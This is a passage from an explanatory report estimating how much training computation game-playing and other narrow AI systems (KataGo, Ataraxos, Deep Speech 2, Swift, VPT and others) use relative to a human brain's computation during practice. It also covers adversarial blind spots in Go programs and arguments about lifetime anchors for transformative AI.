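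Where games can be simulated quickly, developers have little reason to use extra computation to reduce the amount of play a system needs. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) describes a DQN-style system that learned from 10 million transitions, at least 25 times the Atari 100k allowance. It reached a median of about twice the human score over 53 games in 7.5 hours on one graphics card. Truong and colleagues' software is faster still. With the type of network they used for the human comparison, it ran about 350,000 steps a second on a machine with four GPUs. At that speed, the 81 million steps of CoinRun would take about four minutes. A robot or a medical trial can't run thousands of times faster than real time, so the extra computation may be well worth using there.

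Reasoning models make a similar trade while they play. In one game that Botos and colleagues studied, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 12,115 characters before its first move, mostly about which of the coloured squares it might be controlling. When the researchers switched this reasoning off and left only the record of moves, the share of levels the model won fell from 65% to 18%.

### Paying for knowledge in advance

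Much of what Dubey and colleagues hid from their players is knowledge that people acquire in their first two years. At two months, infants expect an object to move as a connected whole. At three to five months they begin to group things that look alike, and by about two years they recognise individual objects quickly and accurately. At 10^15 FLOP/s, two years of brain activity come to:

6.3 × 10^7 s × 10^15 FLOP/s = 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP

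Finishing the original platform game in 1.8 minutes adds only 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly 600,000 times less. Some of the infant's knowledge may be inborn, and much of the brain's activity in those years was unrelated to recognising objects. But a person who masters a new game in two minutes has clearly done most of the learning beforehand.

The same is true of a reasoning model that wins a level after 65 steps. Its developers had already trained it on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for what it had learned there. DDQN had no pretraining and learned each game entirely by playing it. A fair comparison must either count only the person's time on the game and the model's computation while playing, or include both childhood and pretraining. Childhood learning and pretraining computation can each be spread over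 everything the learner goes on to do, but developers can copy a pretrained model as often as they like, while every child has to start again.

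## How better methods and a different stopping point change the ratio

AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five were the first programs to play their games as well as they did, and the first system to reach a milestone rarely does so with the least computation. OpenAI's Rerun learned Dota 2 with a fifth of the computation OpenAI Five used. The savings in Go have been larger, and a developer outside the big AI laboratories found many of them.

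### KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. Its developer, David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo overtook ELF's final version after 19 days on about 27 V100s. KataGo used 1.4 GPU-years to ELF's 74, or about 50 times less compute. To see which changes mattered, Wu removed one component at a time, trained each resulting version for about two days, and estimated how much longer it took to reach the same strength.

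One change was to vary the depth of search. An AlphaZero-style network learns more about good moves from deep searches than from shallow ones. But it also learns to predict the winner, and each game provides only one result to learn that from, so many quick games are more useful for this than a few slow ones. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a random quarter of turns (600 positions, later 1,000) and quickly on the rest (100, later 200), and learned moves only from the deep searches. Without this mixture, training took 1.37 times as long.

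Another change helped KataGo discover surprising moves. Self-play includes some random exploration, but a good move can look bad at first, and the search then drops it. KataGo makes the search return to each move it tries a minimum number of times. If the move still looks bad, the program removes the extra visits from the training data so that the network doesn't learn to play it. This reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 1.25.

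Wu also trained KataGo to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board, so misjudging a corner produces an error in that corner. AlphaZero learns only that it lost, not where on the board it made mistakes. Training took 1.65 times as long without these added targets, and 1.30 times as long without a prediction of the opponent's next move.

One of Wu's other two changes was to add layers that summarise the whole board and pass the result back to every point (a factor of 1.60). Without them, information crosses the board slowly, because each of the network's filters covers only a small patch. The other change was to give the network some facts about Go directly, such as which stones the opponent can capture by force (1.55).

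The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that 9 is too low, because the benefits of several changes were still growing when the two-day tests ended. He attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. KataGo also began with a small network, which needed about 1/24 as much compute per position as the final one, and moved to larger networks as it improved.

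A V100 can perform at most about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. At one-third utilisation, KataGo's 513 GPU-days (27 GPUs for 19 days) come to:

513 × 86,400 s × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.33 ≈ 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP

Counting operations gives a rough check. KataGo recorded 241 million positions, and under its later settings each one required about 1,600 network evaluations (1,000 for the deep search and 200 for each of three quick ones). Each evaluation by the final network takes about 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP. Allowing for the smaller networks and shallower searches used earlier, the total is 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP. This is an overestimate because it treats every board as full-sized, though many games used smaller ones, and assumes a fresh evaluation at every step of every search, so about 2 × 10^21 FLOP looks right.

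Against 10,000 hours of human practice, the compute ratio is:

1.8 × 10^21 ÷ (3.6 × 10^22) ≈ 0.05

The same method gives ELF a ratio of 2.7, compared with 1.0 for AlphaZero and 4.5 for AlphaGo Zero. KataGo's ratio would exceed 1 only if the brain's rate were below about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. KataGo used about 90 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero but only seven times fewer games, so its experience ratio fell much less than its compute ratio. It played 4.2 million games, 420 times as many as a person could play in 10,000 hours at an hour each, compared with 2,900 times for AlphaGo Zero.

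### Cheaper programs in other games

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent can't see. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's program DeepNash, which trained on about 5.5 billion games (7.21 million updates with 768 games each). DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against strong players on an online Stratego site and ranked third there, which is expert level but not superhuman.

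Three years later, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) presented Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. They estimated that training cost a few thousand dollars. Its self-play run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's and used about 1/30 as many games.

When players hide information, self-play can cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the last and losing to the next. Ataraxos damps these cycles by rewarding some randomness and limiting how far each update can change its play. As training goes on, it makes smaller changes and reduces the reward for randomness. It also learns only from moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to the researchers' surprise, improved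 the final result.

Ataraxos trained on 16 H100 GPUs for a week, and on four for another four days to learn to guess hidden pieces. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at one-third utilisation the training took about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, for a ratio of 0.1. If DeepNash used more operations than Ataraxos in proportion to its higher cost, its ratio would be about 44. The true figure is probably lower, because Ataraxos used newer chips, which do more arithmetic per dollar. Ataraxos still played 163 million games, about 16,000 times as many as a person could play in 10,000 hours at an hour per game.

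Generals.io, an online strategy game, gives a similar result. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four GPUs, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. If the GPUs were H200s, which the team used to time its simulator, training took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.02 times the human figure for 10,000 hours of practice. But the game has only several thousand active players, and few of them can have practised that long. For 1,000 hours, the ratio would be 0.2.

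In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network of 6.32 million parameters on eight GPUs for 2.5 days. The run evaluated roughly 100 billion positions at about 8 × 10^8 FLOP each, for a total of about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. That is 1/500 of the computation that the average chess master in Gobet and Campitelli's sample used while practicing. The program's rating was 3,251 when it searched 100,000 positions a move. No person has reached 2,900, but Braun's ratings come from games against a restricted version of the program Stockfish and may not match the human scale exactly. AlphaZero used about a hundred times as much computation to learn chess, but it beat the full-strength Stockfish of its day.

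Braun also tried KataGo's mixture of deep and quick searches, and found no benefit. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their outcomes are often clearer, so extra game results were worth less. The quick searches took 43% of the search effort but contributed no positions for learning moves directly. They also finished early, leaving the GPUs partly idle while the deep searches continued. A forecaster therefore can't apply Wu's factors for Go to another game.

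### Where to stop counting

The totals for AlphaZero and KataGo cover whole training runs, which continued long after the programs had passed the best human players. AlphaZero's Go run made 700,000 updates, but Silver and colleagues report that it overtook AlphaGo Lee after 165,000. Charging it only for those gives:

165,000 ÷ 700,000 × 3.7 × 10^22 ≈ 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP

The ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.24. The ratio for human-level play is probably lower still, since AlphaGo Lee won four of its five games against Lee Sedol. The chess results are less useful here because Stockfish, which AlphaZero passed after 300,000 updates, was already far stronger than any person.

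Wu rated KataGo's best network after 1.75 days of training as equal to a strong professional, and its best after 7.5 days as superhuman. These ratings are approximate and based on games against other programs. KataGo used about 20 GPUs for the first two days and up to 28 afterwards, so it reached strong professional level after roughly 34 GPU-days and superhuman level after roughly 194. Development continued for years, and by 2022 its training had used almost 16,000 GPU-days.

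| Go program | Level reached | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, day 1.75 | Strong professional | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.003 |
| KataGo, day 7.5 | Superhuman | 6.9 × 10^20 | 0.02 |
| KataGo, day 19 | Stronger than ELF | 1.8 × 10^21 | 0.05 |
| AlphaZero, 165,000 updates | Level with AlphaGo Lee | 8.7 × 10^21 | 0.24 |
| AlphaZero, whole run | Stronger than three-day AlphaGo Zero | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.0 |
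| KataGo, 2022 | Far above human champions | 5.7 × 10^22 | 1.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Stronger than AlphaGo Master | 1.6 × 10^23 | 4.5 |

The best controlled measurements of how extra compute improves play come from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. An existing program plays these small boards perfectly, so he could measure the networks against perfect play. Between random and perfect play, the highest strength achieved with a given amount of training compute rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in that compute. In that range, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of their games. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

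Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of relationship in Connect Four and Pentago. KataGo seems to have improved at a comparable rate. It gained 926 Elo points between day 1.75 and day 19 while its GPU time grew fifteenfold, which is nearly 800 points per tenfold increase. The number of operations grew closer to fiftyfold, because the early networks were small, and by that measure the gain is about 550 points per tenfold increase. At Jones's rate, a program that finishes 500 points above the best human has used ten times as much computation as it needed to match that human.

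Strength also depends on how long a program searches during a match. Jones found that ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search. A developer can therefore lower the training ratio by training less and letting the program search for longer. Searching more raised the rating of Braun's chess program from about 1,700 without search to about 2,400 with 100 positions a move and 3,251 with 100,000.

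This trade explains little of KataGo's training ratio. In Wu's rating games, KataGo could evaluate up to 1,600 positions per move, which takes about 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP with the final network. A person who thinks for a minute uses 6 × 10^16 FLOP at the central estimate of the brain's compute rate, over 2,000 times as much.

### Blind spots in the Go programs

A program that beats ordinary opponents can still have weaknesses that a determined opponent would find. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. Their first attempt got KataGo to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules, which a simple fix prevented. Their second attempt found a weakness in KataGo's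 judgement of the game.

In that attack, KataGo builds a chain of stones that loops back on itself, and the attacker surrounds it. KataGo typically rates its winning chances above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole group. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough for it to play well above human level. When KataGo searched ten million, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs.

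Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which is 14% of what KataGo had used by then and more than four times what the whole 19-day run that beat ELF used. Once the weakness was known, a person could exploit it without any computation. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be practically certain to win. Other people have used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

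KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from looped positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- **Training on looped positions.** The updated KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness and won 91% against the December 2023 version at 512 positions, after training with 6% of KataGo's compute.
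- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** A new attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions a move with less than 5% of the defender's compute, though only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds, which had used 26%, won 42% at 65,536.
- **A different type of network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a transformer, the design behind most language models, in case KataGo's small filters were to blame. It lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker at 65,536 positions a move.

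Wang and colleagues suspect that self-play itself leaves programs open to exploitation, because a program that meets only copies of itself never faces an opponent that exploits a mistake they all share. If so, efficient methods may leave out some computation that would have made the program harder to exploit. AlphaStar used three-quarters of its learning agents to find weaknesses in the others, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such mixed populations may be more robust, though they take more computation to train.

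KataGo has surpassed human skill against ordinary opponents without learning everything that a competent amateur knows. A novice can learn to protect a looped group from a short explanation, and a professional who lost to the trick once would be unlikely to fall for it again. KataGo was still losing to variants after more than a year of extra training on such positions. These losses don't refute the claim that it plays better than people in normal games, since people have blind spots too, and no human champion has had to face an opponent that practised for millions of games against a frozen copy of their brain.

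The ratio of 0.05 is therefore for winning normal games. The ratio for playing Go without any weakness that a person would avoid is unknown. With present methods it is probably above 1.6, because the 2022 version of KataGo had that ratio and was easy to exploit. Ataraxos has faced a milder test. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which he knew would not adapt, and he won only once, but nobody has reported training another program to exploit it.

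The table's ratios for Go alone differ by a factor of more than 1,000, even though they all assume the same brain rate and the same 10,000 hours. AlphaGo Zero's 4.5 and KataGo's 0.003 are both reasonable estimates. The first is for a pioneering system at the end of a 40-day run in 2017, and the second is for a later, more efficient method at professional level. A compute ratio is meaningful only with a date, a training method and a skill level, and the skill level should include what kind of opponents the system has faced.

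## Narrow systems outside board and video-game competition

The systems that first mastered Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II used between one-third and 4.5 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 10,000 hours of practice. For other single skills, the ratio can fall far outside that range. Among the cases below, it is under 0.001 for a racing drone and about 140 for a Minecraft-playing system. Practice times for these skills are less well documented than for chess, so each comparison depends on the number of human practice hours assumed. The comparisons again assume that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s.

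### Transcribing speech

Deep Speech 2, built by the Chinese internet company Baidu, turns recorded speech into text. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained the English version on 11,940 hours of transcribed recordings. The network takes in short slices of sound and gives a probability for each possible letter at each moment. Training raises the combined probability of all the letter sequences that fit the transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter falls in the recording.

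OpenAI counted 98 million multiply-and-add steps per slice of sound, with 50 slices a second and 20 passes through the data:

20 × 12,000 × 3,600 × 50 × 98 × 10^6 × 2 × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

OpenAI gets 2.6 × 10^19 with its own rounding and estimates 2.1 × 10^19 from the hardware. The count is based on a network of 72 million parameters. The most accurate version had 100 million, so its total may have been nearer 3.5 × 10^19.

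The natural human comparison is a child learning to understand speech. A child who hears speech for five and a half hours a day reaches 12,000 hours at age six, about when children learn to write words down. The daily figure is an assumption, but doubling or halving it would make little difference here. At 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, the child's total is 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the compute ratio is 0.0006.

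A child also learns to speak and to understand what people mean, while Deep Speech 2 only transcribes. If only a hundredth of the brain's computation went to transcription, the ratio would rise to 0.06, which is still low. The ratio is low because Deep Speech 2 had about as much experience as the child (or 20 times as much, counting repeated passes) but used about 1/1,700 as much computation per second of speech. The Dota 2 system made up for its small network with a vast amount of play. Deep Speech 2 didn't need so much extra experience, probably because every recording came with a correct transcript.

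How well the system performed compared with people depends on the recording. Amodei and colleagues paid people to transcribe the same clips, took the better of two attempts, and compared the percentage of words that the people and the system got wrong.

| Type of speech | Deep Speech 2 (% wrong) | People (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud (1992 test) | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Audiobooks, clearer recordings | 5.3 | 5.8 |
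| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Indian accents | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Real background noise, such as a bus or café | 21.8 | 11.8 |

The ratio of 0.0006 therefore applies to clear, read speech. Amodei and colleagues found that errors fell by about 40% for every tenfold increase in training data. If errors on the noisy recordings fell at the same rate, the system would need about 16 times as much speech, or some 190,000 hours, to match people on them. Training the same network on that much speech, with the same number of passes, would raise the ratio to about 0.01.

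### Racing cars and drones

Sony AI's Gran Turismo Sophy drives in a realistic PlayStation racing game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its training. The team could not speed the game up, so they ran ten consoles with 20 cars each. Together the cars produced 200 hours of driving every hour, and over 45,000 hours in about ten days. The system received the car's speed, its tyre loads and a map of the track as numbers. It earned reward for progress along the course and penalties for leaving the track or hitting walls.

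One V100 GPU, or half of a newer A100, updated the networks. A V100 performs about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at ordinary precision and 1.25 × 10^14 at low precision, so ten days of training at one-third utilisation used between 5 × 10^18 and 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Choosing the cars' actions added less than 1%, because the system made only ten decisions a second and did not search.

A reasonable guess for a champion driver is 10,000 hours of practice, which gives a ratio between 0.0001 and 0.001. But a champion can drive any car on any track, while Wurman and colleagues trained the system separately for each of three pairings of car and track. Using 100 hours of human practice on one pairing instead would raise the ratio to between 0.01 and 0.1.

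Most of the training time went into the last small gains. According to Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022), the system was close to the top 10% of players after one day but needed another eight to ten days to become consistently superhuman. Of 15 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, most passed the best human lap times within ten days, but the slowest took 25 days.

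Driving fast alone was easier for the system than racing against others. In July 2021, four copies of it lost to a team of four top Japanese drivers by 86 points to 70. After Wurman and colleagues enlarged the network and improved the training, the system won the rematch that October by 104 to 52. Self-play alone did not work well because copies of the system never braked slightly early for a corner, as people do, so it did not learn to avoid hitting the car ahead. The researchers added weaker opponents and practice situations that a retired competitive driver helped choose.

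Swift, the system described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), races a real drone through a course of square gates. The researchers trained it in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation with one RTX 3090 graphics card. They then flew the drone for about 50 seconds, measured how its real movements and sensor errors differed from the simulated ones, and trained Swift for another 20 million steps in a simulation that included those differences.

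The network that flies the drone has only about 21,000 parameters. It takes in 31 numbers and returns four, for the total thrust and the rate of turn about each axis. A second network of similar size judges its actions during training. If training used each step ten times, as is common with this method, the total is:

1.2 × 10^8 steps × 44,000 parameters × 2 × (1 + 3 × 10) ≈ 3 × 10^14 FLOP

An estimate based on the hardware is 4 × 10^16, a hundred times more. This is probably much too high, because networks this small leave a graphics card mostly idle. Neither estimate includes the separate network that finds the gates in the camera image.

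The three human champions had a week to practise on the course. Counting that week as 40 hours gives a ratio between 0.000002 and 0.0003. The pilots flew for much less time than that. The researchers recorded at most 469 laps per pilot, which would take under 80 minutes even at a slow ten seconds a lap. Using 80 minutes instead of 40 hours still gives a ratio below 0.01. But the week covers only learning the course, and *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing agents* attributes top pilots' skill to many years of practice in simulators and real races. Counting 10,000 hours for a pilot's whole career gives a ratio of about a millionth at most.

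Swift won 15 of its 25 races and recorded the fastest time by half a second. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for expert pilots, and had an onboard motion sensor, while the pilots could not feel the drone move. But in some ways it had learned less than the pilots. It had no information about its opponent's position, could not recover from a crash, and could fail if the lighting changed.

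### Table tennis

Table tennis adds an opponent who deliberately makes the ball hard to return. Ace, another Sony AI system, is a robot arm with eight joints that plays by the official rules. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues trained its rallying entirely in simulation, one shot at a time (*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, 2026). They rewarded returns that landed with a chosen speed, spin or position, and trained several networks for different kinds of shot. They could not reward it for winning points because they had no good model of how a person would answer each shot.

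In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite amateurs and lost both matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace beat seven ranked professionals, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world.

The elite players had each trained for more than ten years, averaging 20 hours a week in the most recent year. Ten years at that pace come to 10,400 hours, or 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. This probably overstates their training in the early years, but it leaves out any training beyond ten years. A modern H100 chip at one-third utilisation would take three and a half years to perform that much computation. Ace's networks are roughly as large as Gran Turismo Sophy's, so its ratio is very likely below 1, but a firmer figure would require the number of chips and the training time.

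### Minecraft, and a skill that people lack

VPT (Video PreTraining), a 2022 OpenAI system, learned to play Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. It learned mainly by imitating about 70,000 hours (eight years) of recorded human play, then improved through reinforcement learning. Its training compute was roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP, close to OpenAI Five's.

VPT can make diamond tools, which takes a long series of steps, but many ordinary players manage this too. Ten thousand hours would therefore be the wrong comparison. If a new player needs 100 hours, which is only a guess, the compute ratio is:

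5 × 10^22 ÷ (100 × 3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 140

A guess of 1,000 hours instead of 100 would lower the ratio of training computation to 14. If the person played for 100 hours, VPT had 700 times as much experience and used about a fifth as much computation per second of play as the person did. The other systems used far less computation per second than VPT.

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. Nobody can do this by looking at the sequence, however long they train. Biologists find the shapes through laboratory experiments, such as scattering X-rays off crystals of the protein. The compute ratio can't be calculated here because there is no human learning to put in the denominator. Using the hours biologists spend on an experiment instead would compare a calculation with a measurement, which wouldn't show how efficiently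 people or AlphaFold learn.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Human hours used | Experience ratio | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 12,000, speech heard by age six | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | 5 × 10^18 to 4 × 10^19 | 10,000, a champion's practice | 4.5 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Swift, one course | 3 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^16 | 40, the practice week | 8 | 0.000002 to 0.0003 |
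| Swift, whole skill | 3 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^16 | 10,000, a pilot's career | 0.03 | 10^-8 to 10^-6 |
| VPT | 5 × 10^22 | 100, an ordinary player | 700 | 140 |
| Ace | Unknown | 10,400, an elite amateur's training | Unknown | Probably below 1 |
| AlphaFold | Not compared | None | Undefined | Undefined |

Swift's experience ratios assume that each simulated step lasted a hundredth of a second, which makes about 330 hours of flying.

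### Why the ratios differ so much

As with DQN's low ratio, most of the spread comes from the size of the network. VPT's network has about half a billion parameters, about 24,000 times as many as Swift's. Swift's could be tiny because other software had turned the camera images into 31 useful numbers, while VPT had to work from the pictures on the screen. A low ratio can therefore mean that engineers solved much of the problem before training began, since the total does not include their work.

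A fast simulator lets a system gain experience quickly. Swift's simulator ran more than 300 times faster than real time on one workstation. Gran Turismo ran only at normal speed, and the system that learned from it had 4.5 times a champion's practice, compared with 40,000 times for OpenAI Five. The slow simulation may have kept this ratio low by limiting how much the system could drive. The simulator also has to be accurate. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested other methods in a simulation with realistic sensor errors, none that lacked real flight data completed a lap.

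Where no suitable simulator exists, recorded human examples can take its place, and people's brains have then done part of the work. The people who transcribed Deep Speech 2's test clips spent about 27 seconds on each clip of roughly five seconds. At that pace, transcribing 12,000 hours would take 65,000 hours:

65,000 × 3.6 × 10^18 ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 9,000 times the computation used to train the network. It is an upper estimate, because some of the recordings were of people reading existing text aloud. The 70,000 hours of play used to train VPT come to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times VPT's training compute. Leaving these amounts out is fair if the human total also leaves out teachers, since children learn to talk from adults, whose brains are also computing, and new Minecraft players watch videos.

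The estimate of human learning also varies, because some skills draw more on earlier life than others. Learning to understand speech takes up much of early childhood, so counting a child's whole life to age six instead of only the hours of listening lowers Deep Speech 2's ratio by a factor of about four. Counting a pilot's whole life to age 20 instead of only the practice week lowers Swift's ratio by a factor of more than 4,000. The pilots needed few laps because they could already race, while Swift started with random parameters and had to learn to fly as well.

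### Only mastered skills can appear

As with the games, only skills that a developer could afford to master can have a measured ratio, which biases the sample. The highest ratio that can turn up is:

highest ratio = largest affordable training run ÷ (B × T)

If a skill takes people 10,000 hours to learn, researchers limited to 10^23 FLOP, about the size of the largest game-playing runs, cannot observe a ratio of training compute to human learning compute above 2.8. For a university group running one RTX 3090 for a year, which provides about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, the limit is 0.01.

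The limit is higher for skills that people learn quickly, which is why VPT could have a ratio of 140. It also rises as budgets grow. As larger budgets let developers take on harder tasks, the average ratio for newly mastered skills could increase even while training methods become more efficient.

However, a skill can be missing from a table of ratios without having a high ratio. Researchers have built table tennis robots since 1983, but Dürr and colleagues describe Ace as the first to compete with elite players. Earlier projects often used ball launchers, restricted the playing area or ignored spin. Ace needed nine cameras to locate the ball, three more to measure spin by following the ball's printed logo, and an arm fast enough to return a professional's shot. A table made in 2024 would have left out table tennis even if the training took little compute.

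## Whether the ratios carry over to transformative tasks

Nobody has trained a system to do a transformative task, such as most of the work of a scientist, so no compute ratio exists for one. Extrapolating from games gives different results depending on which ratio is held fixed. OpenAI Five used about 2.5 times as much computation as a human expert's brain performs during practice, but it had about 40,000 times as much experience. If the compute ratio carries over, transformative AI would take roughly as much computation as a brain performs during a human upbringing, or 10^24 FLOP. If the experience ratio carries over, and the system uses as much computation per second of experience as a brain, the total would be tens of thousands of times higher.

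### Total compute as a measure of ability

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in 2022 that total compute is what matters. In his model, the ability of any well-designed learning system, brain or machine, is roughly proportional to the computation it performs while learning:

ability ≈ operations per second × seconds of learning

He reasons that animals are less likely to survive if their brains waste energy, and companies lose money if their networks waste computing power, so both brains and networks end up fairly efficient and differ mostly in scale. If so, it should matter little whether a developer trains a large network briefly or a small one for longer. The Atari results give this some support, since BBF used 1/500 as much play as DQN but a broadly similar amount of computation.

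For animals, Cannell multiplies the number of synapses by 100 operations per second and by the time the animal takes to mature. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds, so its total is 10^17. These are 12 of the 17 learning systems he lists:

| System | Computation while learning, by Cannell's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (worm) | 10^11 |
| DQN | 4 × 10^15 |
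| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 4 × 10^19 |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT (Minecraft) | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 (a language model from 2020) | 3 × 10^23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

The human total is ten times the lifetime anchor because Cannell estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 FLOP/s. He expected that between 2026 and 2032 the largest training runs would reach 10^25 FLOP and AI would match human intelligence. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032 at 75%.

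His best evidence is a comparison of networks with brain regions that do similar work. A vision model from OpenAI used about 10^21 FLOP in training, the same as his estimate for a monkey's visual cortex. GPT-3 used about a third as much as the language areas of a human brain. These ratios are close to those for the big game-playing systems, and researchers have found that the internal activity of language models predicts activity in the brain's language areas. But the brain-region totals depend on rough guesses, such as that language takes up a tenth of the human brain, and nobody has shown that the machine and the brain region are equally good at the same job.

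The fit is less impressive than the table suggests. Six of Cannell's entries are whole brains, and ranking them by computation matches the usual ranking of those animals' intelligence. But so does ranking them by number of synapses, or by time to maturity, which runs from about a day for the worm to 30 years for a person. So we can't tell from these six animals whether the product of synapses and time is what matters. The long-finned pilot whale is a better test. It has about 2.5 times as many neurons in its cortex as a person, so its total computation should be at least close to ours, even though it matures sooner. Cannell attributes the whale's more modest achievements to its limited opportunities to learn and use tools. That is reasonable, but it means that ability depends on something besides computation.

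The choice of machines matters even more. Cannell lists the original AlphaGo, at 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which puts Go between a lizard and a cat. AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP would move Go above the raven and close to GPT-3, although it could only play Go. OpenAI Five would also rank above the raven. KataGo reached strong professional level with 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the training compute of programs that play Go at least as well as professionals varies by a factor of more than 1,000.

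Cannell describes computation as limiting ability without guaranteeing it. He also lists the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed about 5 × 10^28 operations without any learning. AlphaGo Zero is consistent with his view, since a developer can use a large amount of compute to train a narrow skill. But his view also implies that a training run of 10^25 FLOP need not produce anything like human intelligence.

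Ranking machines among animals is also a matter of judgement, because the two have so few tasks in common. Cannell's table puts GPT-3 more than ten times above the raven. Cotra's framework implied that the models of 2020, including GPT-3, should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw nothing that obviously contradicted this. A trend that covers fourteen orders of magnitude can hold despite disagreements of that size, but a factor of a thousand in the required computation could move a forecast date by many years.

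### If someone finds the brain's algorithm

A separate argument for the lifetime anchor makes no use of the ratios from games. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Steven Byrnes makes four assumptions for the sake of argument, though he does not fully believe them:

- Human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm.
- That algorithm is fundamentally different from today's neural networks.
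- People are capable of understanding it, but nobody does yet.
- Someone will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI.

Given these assumptions, Byrnes thinks there is at least a 25% chance that developers would have mature, large-scale systems within ten years of the discovery, and that training one would cost less than $10 million. The vast experience that OpenAI Five needed would then be irrelevant, because a brain-like algorithm should learn from about as little experience as a brain does. It would also be unsurprising that companies had not built such a system, since nobody has discovered the algorithm.

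He expects the computation to end up well below 10^24 FLOP, because running the brain's algorithm directly should take far less than imitating the cells that carry it out. For example, a circuit of 30 neurons might only produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

Byrnes also objects to multiplying the anchor by a further factor because machines are less efficient than nature. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw:

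10^15 ÷ (5 × 10^9) = 200,000 watts

The brain uses about 20 watts, so expressing its work in computer operations already makes the machine 10,000 times less efficient. He thinks adding another factor of 1,000 would count the same disadvantage twice.

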